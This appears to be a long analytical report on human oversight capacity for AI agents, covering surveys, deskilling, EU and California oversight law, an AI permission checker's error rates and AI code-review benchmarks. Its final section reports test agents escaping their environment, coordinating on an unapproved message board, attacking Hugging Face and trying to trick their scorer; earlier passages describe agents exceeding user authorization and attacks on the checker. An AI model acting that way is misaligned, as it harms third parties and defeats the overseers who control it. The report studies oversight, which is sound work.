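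A quick check reveals only some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks plausible. If the labels describe a leg that changes state every ten frames, a one-frame shift mislabels one frame in ten. Live monitoring also leaves little time to interpret a problem, because the agent keeps working and may change its plan. The fieldwork provides little direct evidence about live monitoring, since the team mostly examined results and logs after each run.

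Steering can prevent errors, but it requires the user to anticipate them. The team debated whether to give the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, or to add intermediate steps and other guidance. An agent given too little guidance may misunderstand the task, but a scientist who gives too much has already done part of the work. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, while the detailed ones used more tokens and so cost more.

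Detailed instructions are easier to justify when many agents do the same job. If a guide takes four hours to write and saves ten minutes of checking per run, it takes 24 runs to recover the time spent writing it. Sumner's guide for translating Bun applied to 1,448 files, but a manager whose 24 agents do unrelated jobs would have to write a separate guide for each.

These cases come from one laboratory whose purpose was to test agents, so they can't show how often such errors occur elsewhere. But they show that an error can survive a check of the final answer, and ordinary users may have even less time to check anything more. Passi and Singh argue that users who lack the time, information or authority to supervise properly become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. They want employers to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or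 make it redo the work.

### Trust and responsibility

Many employers don't seem to have settled these questions. Tinkoff and colleagues asked how widely organizations used agents, while Deloitte's *State of AI 2026* (2026) and *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) asked whether organizations could govern them. *Workers want to hand over a third of their jobs to AI* reports what workers told Asana, which makes workplace software. Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* covers workers' worries, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers developers' precautions. Most of the sponsors sell agents or advice about them.

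| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, for McKinsey | 1,719 people, May–June 2026 | 40% at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said theirs was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller ones, 22% |
| Deloitte, international survey | 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries | 21% said their organization had mature governance for agents |
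| Deloitte, US survey | 501 senior managers and executives at organizations at least piloting agents, April–June 2026 | 70% did not feel able to trust and govern agents |
| *Workers want to hand over a third of their jobs to AI*, for Asana | 2,025 US and UK workers, August 2025 | A third said nobody was responsible for agents' mistakes, or didn't know who was |
| Salesforce, with YouGov | 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand | 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern |
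| Stack Overflow, a website for programmers | 1,100 developers and other professionals, April 2026 | 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems |

The 21% figure depends on a demanding standard. In Deloitte's *AI agents scaling faster*, mature governance includes clear limits on which decisions an agent can make alone, live monitoring for unusual behaviour, and records of everything the agent did. An organization with only some of these might still supervise a few low-risk agents adequately.

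The workers in Asana's survey who named someone disagreed about who was to blame, with 22% blaming the person using the agent, 20% the IT department and 9% the agent's creator. Senior responsibility can also be unclear. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual accountable for AI. Such a company could still make a manager responsible for each agent.

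Only 19% of organizations in Asana's survey measured their agents' errors. This may be the figure that matters most for how many agents a company can use, because a manager who doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether a supervisor can oversee another agent. Without error rates, it is also hard to interpret the finding that 62% of workers in the same survey called agents unreliable. They may have fairly judged the agents they had in August 2025, or they may have been reacting to a few memorable failures.

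One workplace trial suggests that a few failures can sharply reduce some people's use of an AI system. ITPro describes a ten-month study by the security company eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which 45 security analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Only 4% of the questions asked for a recommendation, which suggests that the analysts preferred to make the decisions themselves. Some analysts hardly used GPT-4 after an isolated error or a refusal to answer. People could lose trust in agents just as quickly, although GPT-4 was not acting as an agent in this study.

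In Deloitte's US survey, respondents reported obstacles besides trust and governance: 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data, and 67% said connecting agents to their systems was too costly and complex. A company that solved its oversight problems might therefore still struggle to use more agents.

Computing costs were a less common complaint. In McKinsey's survey, about 20% said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had constrained their organization's use of AI. But the 92 respondents who reported the greatest financial benefit from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs constrained their use of coding agents. Computing power may become a more important limit once a company has worked out how to use agents well, though these companies also use more agents, so they would have larger bills in any case.

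### How many agents people say they run

Practitioners mostly report managing small numbers of agents. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive who advises on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he runs no more than two or three at once, although he has heard people say that engineers should use ten. The chief executive of the AI startup Daytona says in Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* that 16 engineers there each oversee about five agents on average. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* mentions an Anthropic engineer who had a few agents running throughout an interview and said they made him more productive.

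The numbers in these anecdotes are similar to the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers could comfortably manage, but most of the anecdotes also come from people who work with coding agents. None of these people reported how many errors they missed, so someone who runs five agents may be supervising them less carefully than someone who runs two.

Larger numbers may refer to whole teams. In a survey by Temporal, a software vendor, the median was five agents, but a few large answers, up to 256, raised the mean to 10.7. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* shows that one version of the question was about how many agents the respondent's team was running. If five people share five agents, there is only one agent per person. Many developers may also be far from any limit on their attention, since 68% of Stack Overflow's respondents preferred single-agent setups.

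Experience managing people may not help much with managing agents. Entrepreneur reports that Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux who manages both, told Business Insider that agents can be more demanding than people. They need extensive preparation, and she has to keep checking their progress and deciding whether to run them again.

### Losing the skill to supervise

A person who can supervise five agents today may not be able to do so in ten years if she stops doing the work herself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. She may lose the ability to sense when a clause is missing, which lawyers develop by writing hundreds of contracts. The essay argues that more capable AI could therefore weaken oversight, but it doesn't measure any loss of skill.

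The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without the AI than they had before its introduction. Regular use of the AI may have made them less attentive or less skilled. But the researchers compared the periods before and after the introduction and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed.

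The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two abilities probably overlap, because a doctor who overlooks a growth without AI is also likely to overlook one that the AI has missed. The overlap may be smaller in other jobs, such as editing, where a person can often spot a weak argument without being able to write a better one.

If supervisors' skills do decline, an organization could lose oversight bandwidth even with the same number of supervisors, because each would need more time to reach a sound judgment or would miss more errors. The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. Practicing for half a day a week would take a tenth of a supervisor's time, and so reduce the number of agents she could supervise by about a tenth.

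New supervisors are a separate problem, because they don't yet have any skill to preserve. Suppose a company has 100 expert reviewers, each of whom needed five years of junior work to qualify and then stays for 20. Five leave every year, so the company needs 25 people in training at any time. If it gives all its junior work to agents and stops hiring trainees, those already in training will fill the vacancies for five years. The number of reviewers will then fall by five a year, leaving 50 after 15 years.

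The company could avoid this by reserving some work for trainees or by finding a faster way to teach them. Since feedback seemed to help the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, having trainees review past work with known errors might replace some of the lost practice. The company would have to start early, because the shortage would not show in the number of qualified reviewers for the first five years.

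## What laws and liability require of the human overseer

An employer short of expert reviewers can often let more of its agents' work go out unchecked, but the law forbids this for some decisions. The strictest rules require a person to take part in every decision, so the hours of human work grow with the number of decisions. Some looser rules require only that a person be able to step in. Others leave the checking up to the organization but hold it responsible for the outcome.

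| What the rule requires | Example | What determines the human hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in each decision | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions | The number of decisions |
| A person can intervene | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The risk, and how much watching it calls for |
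| Someone answers for the outcome | Ordinary negligence law | How much checking the organization thinks is worth the money |

Making an organization liable for its AI's errors may lead to little human checking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its website chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. If one answer in 5,000 led to such a claim, the expected cost would be 13 cents an answer. An airline that had to pay an employee a dollar to check each answer would save money by paying the claims instead.

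### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which it classifies mainly by their purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The duties therefore probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that writes ordinary software. They were postponed in July 2026 and now apply from December 2, 2027 in these fields and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

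Article 14 governs how the provider, usually the developer, designs the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organization using it to take, or do both.

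Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. None of this requires anyone to look at every output, so one person with a good display and a stop button could lawfully oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, if the oversight is effective and proportionate to the risk.

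Paragraph 5 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each confirmation takes one minute, two people checking 1,000 matches spend about 33 hours in total, compared with 17 for one person. The second check adds little if both people are fooled by the same close resemblances, just as an AI checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the agent it checks.

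The two-person rule has a large gap, because EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the ground that the check would be disproportionate. The rule may also require only one additional employee, because a recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The table summarizes the May 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 26*. The July amendments left the first two paragraphs unchanged, as the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

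| Paragraph | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 3 | Meet its other legal duties too; it stays free to organize its own staff and resources |
| 4 | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| 5 | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents |
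| 6 | Keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 7 | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
| 8 | If it is a public body, register its use and avoid unregistered systems |
| 9 | Use the provider's information in any data protection assessment it has to make |
| 10 | Get authorization, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recordings biometrically for a particular suspect or convicted person, with some exceptions |
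| 11 | Tell people when a system in the listed fields makes or helps make decisions about them |
| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities |

Paragraph 2 has the most effect on how much oversight a company can provide, because it requires overseers to understand the work and have the authority to overrule the system. A company can't meet this requirement by hiring temporary staff who lack either. But paragraph 3 lets the company decide how many overseers to assign, so the Act sets no ratio of people to agents.

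The number of agents a company can assign to each overseer will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a trained employee has a stop button, but would need something like a trial with planted errors to find out whether she would notice when to press it. A company could pass the checklist with far more agents per person than it could pass the trial.

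### When a machine has decided alone

GDPR Article 22 already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treated this as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

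SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, argued that it only supplied a score and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case to the CJEU had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally decide.

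An organization therefore can't rely on merely having a person somewhere after the machine. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, and it doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a case.

A Dutch case dealt more directly with weak human review. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the team's review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports. The court had no examples or counts of cases in which the team spoke to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). Because the appeal depended on what Uber could prove, records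 of what reviewers did and how often they changed the result are almost as important as the reviews.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints by 171 drivers in France, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). If human review cost €60 an hour, for illustration, the fine would have paid for about 82 million ten-minute reviews. Uber is contesting the fine. It says the authority examined policies that Uber dropped years ago, and that Uber's decisions now include human review and a chance to appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026).

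European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that for human involvement to be real, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Spanish authority's criteria also start with whether the person has the power to change the result, according to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA’s guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*.

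### California's law on firing

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it wrong or can't corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person checked the result.

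The law is less clear about how much work the check involves. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version required an "independent investigation". The final law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards will find the same absences and may confirm the flag, even though the personnel file might show that the employee was on protected leave.

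The law also doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that this gap will lead to litigation. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. The earlier version would have protected drivers who work as independent contractors, but the final text covers only employees.

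The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review takes half an hour and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, skipping it saves $30, which is more than the expected penalty if the chance of being penalized is below 6%. This calculation understates the risk to a large employer, because prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and an order to stop.

### Staffing 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose a company's agents prepare 10,000 decisions a day about customers' accounts, each with serious consequences for the customer. If reviewing a decision takes ten minutes, the company needs about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it takes 20 seconds, the company needs about seven. It can rely on the smaller number only if a 20-second review satisfies the law.

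A 20-second review probably doesn't count as meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR if the decision depends on disputed facts. Nobody can consider all the relevant data about a suspected fraud in that time. It might be enough if the only question is whether an identity document has expired. None of the laws in this section sets a minimum review time, and neither does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so a company that chose 20 seconds would have to show that its reviewers could and did change results. If its agents make 10,000 decisions a day and are wrong 0.3% of the time, they make 30 errors a day. Reviewers who overturn two decisions a day would be letting at least 28 of those errors through, and a court might well call their oversight symbolic.

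The company also has alternatives to looking at everything.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | People | Legal difficulty under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every decision | 1,667 | 208 | Little, if reviewers have real authority |
| Twenty seconds on every decision | 56 | 7 | The review may be only symbolic |
| Ten minutes on each of 1,000 refusals | 167 | 21 | The 9,000 automatic approvals may still need an exception |
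| Ten minutes on each of 200 decisions that customers contest | 33 | 4 | The company needs a valid exception for all 10,000 |

The last arrangement takes fewer people than the 20-second reviews, and each review is a real one. But it corrects errors only when customers notice them and know they can complain. The exceptions are also limited. Automating a decision isn't necessary for a contract merely because it is cheaper, and consent given to an employer may not be free.

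Where it applies, the AI Act leaves more room for a fifth arrangement. The same seven people could review about 333 doubtful-looking decisions a day, spending ten minutes on each, and monitor the rest through statistics. That may well be more effective than looking briefly at all 10,000. But if the other 9,667 decisions seriously affect people, the company still needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act doesn't replace. Under California's law, 20 seconds might be enough if a reviewer can match the system's output to a record in that time, but whether courts would call this corroboration is untested.

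### Signatures, lawsuits and insurance

Liability can limit delegation even when no law forbids an agent to do the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. The judge said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court questioned them, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

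If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes two and a half hours. One careful lawyer can therefore sign about three briefs a day, however many agents draft them. A firm could have junior staff or software do the checking, but the lawyer who signs still needs a good reason to trust them. Her time limits how many briefs she can sign, and so does the risk that a court will sanction her or a regulator will end her career.

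An analysis published by Mondaq argues that habitually deferring to an agent can also weaken a professional's defence after something goes wrong. A doctor or financial adviser would normally defend herself by showing that she exercised the independent judgment her role requires, but a record of thousands of quick approvals suggests she did not. The analysis recommends checks on random samples outside the normal review queue and clear backing for staff who stop an agent.

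Some legislatures are turning such professional norms into statutes. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another new state law prohibits lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

Where an organization's only obligation is to pay for harm, it could sometimes buy insurance instead of paying for review. In the staffing example, if each of the 30 daily errors costs $1,000, the expected loss is $30,000 a day. Reviewing every decision for ten minutes at $60 an hour costs $100,000 a day, so a policy priced at $40,000 a day would be cheaper even if the reviewers caught every error.

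Insurance only shifts the financial cost of errors to the insurer. It doesn't make an automated decision a human one under Article 22, and it can't restore a suspended licence or undo a wrongful arrest. It also works best when losses are independent and insurers have a long record of them. Copies of one agent share the same faults, so a bad update could produce thousands of claims in a week, and errors that nobody notices never enter the record. An insurer might therefore require some review before selling a policy. Seven people spending ten minutes on each decision could review a random sample of 333 a day. They would see about one error a day, which over several months is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Where the law doesn't require review of each decision, insurance could replace most individual review, but probably not sampling.

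### Whether a required human protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies assume that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they often can't, as do the experiments on reviewers of AI agents. Such a rule gives a government agency a reason to adopt a flawed system, because the human reviewer makes it look safe. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it.

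Suppose an agency's staff get 5% of benefit claims wrong, and a cheaper automated system gets 10% wrong. The agency would reject the system without human review, but adopts it because staff will check the results. If they catch 40% of the errors and introduce none, 6% of decisions are still wrong, compared with 5% before. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm.

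In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the source of the term that Passi and Singh use, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The car part protects the driver, but directing blame at the nearest person protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, automated systems left operators to deal with confusing emergencies, and the operators then took much of the blame.

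Elish's argument partly fits the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car hit her while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Elish's argument applies less well to the lawyers in *Mata*, who could have discovered in minutes that the cases were invented.

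Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the better ones require more than a token human. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, the Amsterdam court examined Uber's claim of human review instead of accepting it, and the Dutch fine was imposed on the company rather than its staff in Kraków. This answers Elish well on regulatory penalties, but it is less reassuring for the drivers because the fine came about four years after the period it covered.

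Another defence is that without a rule, there might be no review at all. Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 947, argued in a statement from his office that employers already use AI to manage workers without safeguards and that the law would stop them from relying entirely on AI. In the example, mandatory review reduces the agency's errors from 10% to 6% if it would have automated its decisions anyway, but raises them from 5% to 6% if it would otherwise have kept its human process. Green's objection is therefore strongest for public bodies that need a justification before they can adopt a system, and weaker for private employers that need no permission.

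Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), also criticize careless rules, but they describe roles for a person that don't depend on catching errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity, explaining a decision or slowing a process down. A driver who has lost her income may value a chance to tell her side even if the reviewer rarely changes the result, but a reviewer with 20 seconds can't give her that chance either.

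Regulators could address much of Green's criticism by using the more demanding tests of compliance with the AI Act. The company with seven reviewers would then have to plant known errors among its 10,000 decisions and report how many the reviewers caught.

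## What happens when agents are given more authority

Laws that require human review cover only some of the decisions that agents make. No such law stops a programmer from letting a coding agent run commands without asking, and an organization that is short of overseers can give its agents more decision authority at any time. The number of agents it can use may then depend less on how much time its people have for oversight than on how much damage the agents do.

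### An AI checker in place of the approval prompt

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that constant prompting makes people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic therefore built "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

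The agent doesn't need the checker's approval to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project folder, since the user can undo those edits. The checker compares most other actions, such as commands and web requests, with the user's instructions. It never receives the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The agent consults the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

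Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, and the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

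In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic warns that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because its checker doesn't monitor some file edits.

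The human review that the checker replaces may be much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

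People would also have added little to the checker's decisions. The checker missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their failures had been independent of the checker's, so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own software, so they may have been less careful. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, and for those users the checker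 adds oversight.

### Two million actions for the price of ten thousand

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. At the published error rates, the checker stops about 40 harmless actions and 8.3 harmful ones, or about 48 in all, and lets 1.7 harmful ones pass. If a person reviewed every stopped action, the attention once spent on 10,000 prompts would cover about 2 million actions, and the checker would let about 350 harmful ones pass.

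This calculation depends on the assumptions that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that people used to review every action, that a stopped action takes no longer to judge than an ordinary prompt, and that people never approve a harmful action the checker has stopped. It also treats the error rates as exact, although the uncertainty in the 17% alone means the 350 could be between about 190 and 630.

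The checker works in two stages, and Anthropic also published error rates for the first, a fast filter that stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the filter stopped, which removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The table compares the filter alone and the full two-stage checker with people who review everything as carelessly as the paid testers did.

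| Who approves | Human reviews per 10,000 actions | Harmful actions that pass, per 10,000 | Actions covered by 10,000 human reviews | Harmful actions that pass in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions | 10,000 | 8.6 | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| The fast filter, then a person who makes no mistakes | 858 | 0.7 | 116,000 | 7.7 |
| The full checker, then a person who makes no mistakes | 48 | 1.7 | 2.07 million | 352 |

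With the full checker, each action is about one-fifth as likely to do harm as with careless human review, but total harm is about 40 times greater because agents take about 200 times as many actions. An organization that wanted no more total harm than before could let its agents take only about 50,000 actions. It would have plenty of human attention left, so the limit would be the harm it was willing to accept. With the fast filter, the organization could cover nearly 12 times as many actions as the careless reviewers did, with slightly less total harm.

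These results are sensitive to how people treat the checker's stops. If people refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions the checker stopped, 8.9 of the original 10 would pass, slightly more than if the same people had reviewed everything. They would probably refuse more, because about one stop in six would be a real danger, compared with one prompt in a thousand, and people find more faults when faults are common, as the picture-search experiment showed. Auto mode mostly avoids the problem by returning stops to the agent instead of asking a person to override them.

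The error rates may also improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

But approving actions is only one of the demands on a supervisor's attention. Anthropic reports that organizations using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, far less than the 200-fold increase in the example. Some of that gain may come from keen users who were already speeding up. At Nuro, the self-driving company, agents work overnight and people review the finished pull requests in the morning. An engineer there typically runs three or four sessions at once, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which is no more than OpenAI's engineers could comfortably manage before they had Symphony.

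### How good AI reviewers are at judging finished work

To go much further, an organization would also have to delegate the review of finished work, as He and colleagues' company began to do. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested four AI code reviewers on 184 pull requests in which people had already found problems. They turned 234 of the human reviewers' comments into automatic tests. An AI reviewer commented on the original code, and a coding agent revised the code to address those comments. If the revision passed the test, the AI reviewer had in effect found the problem.

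Each of the four reviewers found between 20% and 32% of the problems, and together they found 41.5%. If they had missed problems independently, they would have found about 69%. The shortfall looks like the result of the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues, although some problems may have been hard for anyone to find without knowing the project. Either way, an organization that adds a second or third AI reviewer should expect less added protection than it would get from independent reviewers.

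Despite the low scores, Zhang and colleagues judged 84% of a sample of 92 comments useful. The AI reviewers often raised unusual inputs and missing tests, but seldom design or documentation, which depend more on a project's conventions. The benchmark also favours people because it consists entirely of problems that a person had found, many of which a second human reviewer might well have missed.

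A different benchmark avoids that bias by using defects that were discovered after the code was in use. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 174 known defects to the pull request that introduced it, then had AI systems review that pull request. The best systems detected about a third of the defects and a little under half of the most severe ones. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is no longer among the leaders, so current AI reviewers may do better. The human participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did not do much better, fixing 39% of silent defects, though in much smaller programs.

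Pereira and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Code Assist. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. If a team asked its programmers whether the comments were helpful, they would say yes, even though the tool would miss most defects.

AI review results vary a lot between benchmarks. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one on which the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%. In its own experiment, three AI reviewers covered only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns people had raised about the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The reviewers did best at noticing outdated instructions, which they could check against the code, and missed concerns that depended on developers' unwritten knowledge. One instruction file can guide many agents, so AI review seems weakest on the documents that matter most for directing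 large numbers of agents.

AI reviewers also take up human time, because someone has to decide what to do with their comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of 278,790 review conversations mentioned earlier, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. If judging a suggestion takes a minute, developers spend about six minutes for each AI suggestion they adopt and less than two for each human one. In a sample of the rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24%, the developer fixed the code differently, so some rejected suggestions had still pointed to a real problem.

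*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher acceptance than Zhong and colleagues found. Developers marked 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. But anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the code changed in the direction it proposed and the change stayed in the program. When developers discussed a comment but left it unresolved, common reasons were that the code was deliberately written that way or that the comment was wrong.

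Projects also merged a smaller share of the pull requests that only AI systems had reviewed, 45.2% compared with 68.4% for those that only people had reviewed (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*). This doesn't show that AI review lowered the merge rate, because maintainers may not have bothered to comment on changes they never intended to accept.

The permission checker catches over 80% of dangerous actions, while most code reviewers catch a third of defects or fewer. This is probably because the checker's task is easier. A model can often detect from a command that it would delete shared data or send a file outside the company, but judging whether a million lines of code are right requires knowing what the program should do. An organization can therefore delegate approvals sooner than it can delegate judgment of the results.

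### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The most serious known cases of overreach happened while AI companies were testing their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security weaknesses when hundreds of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

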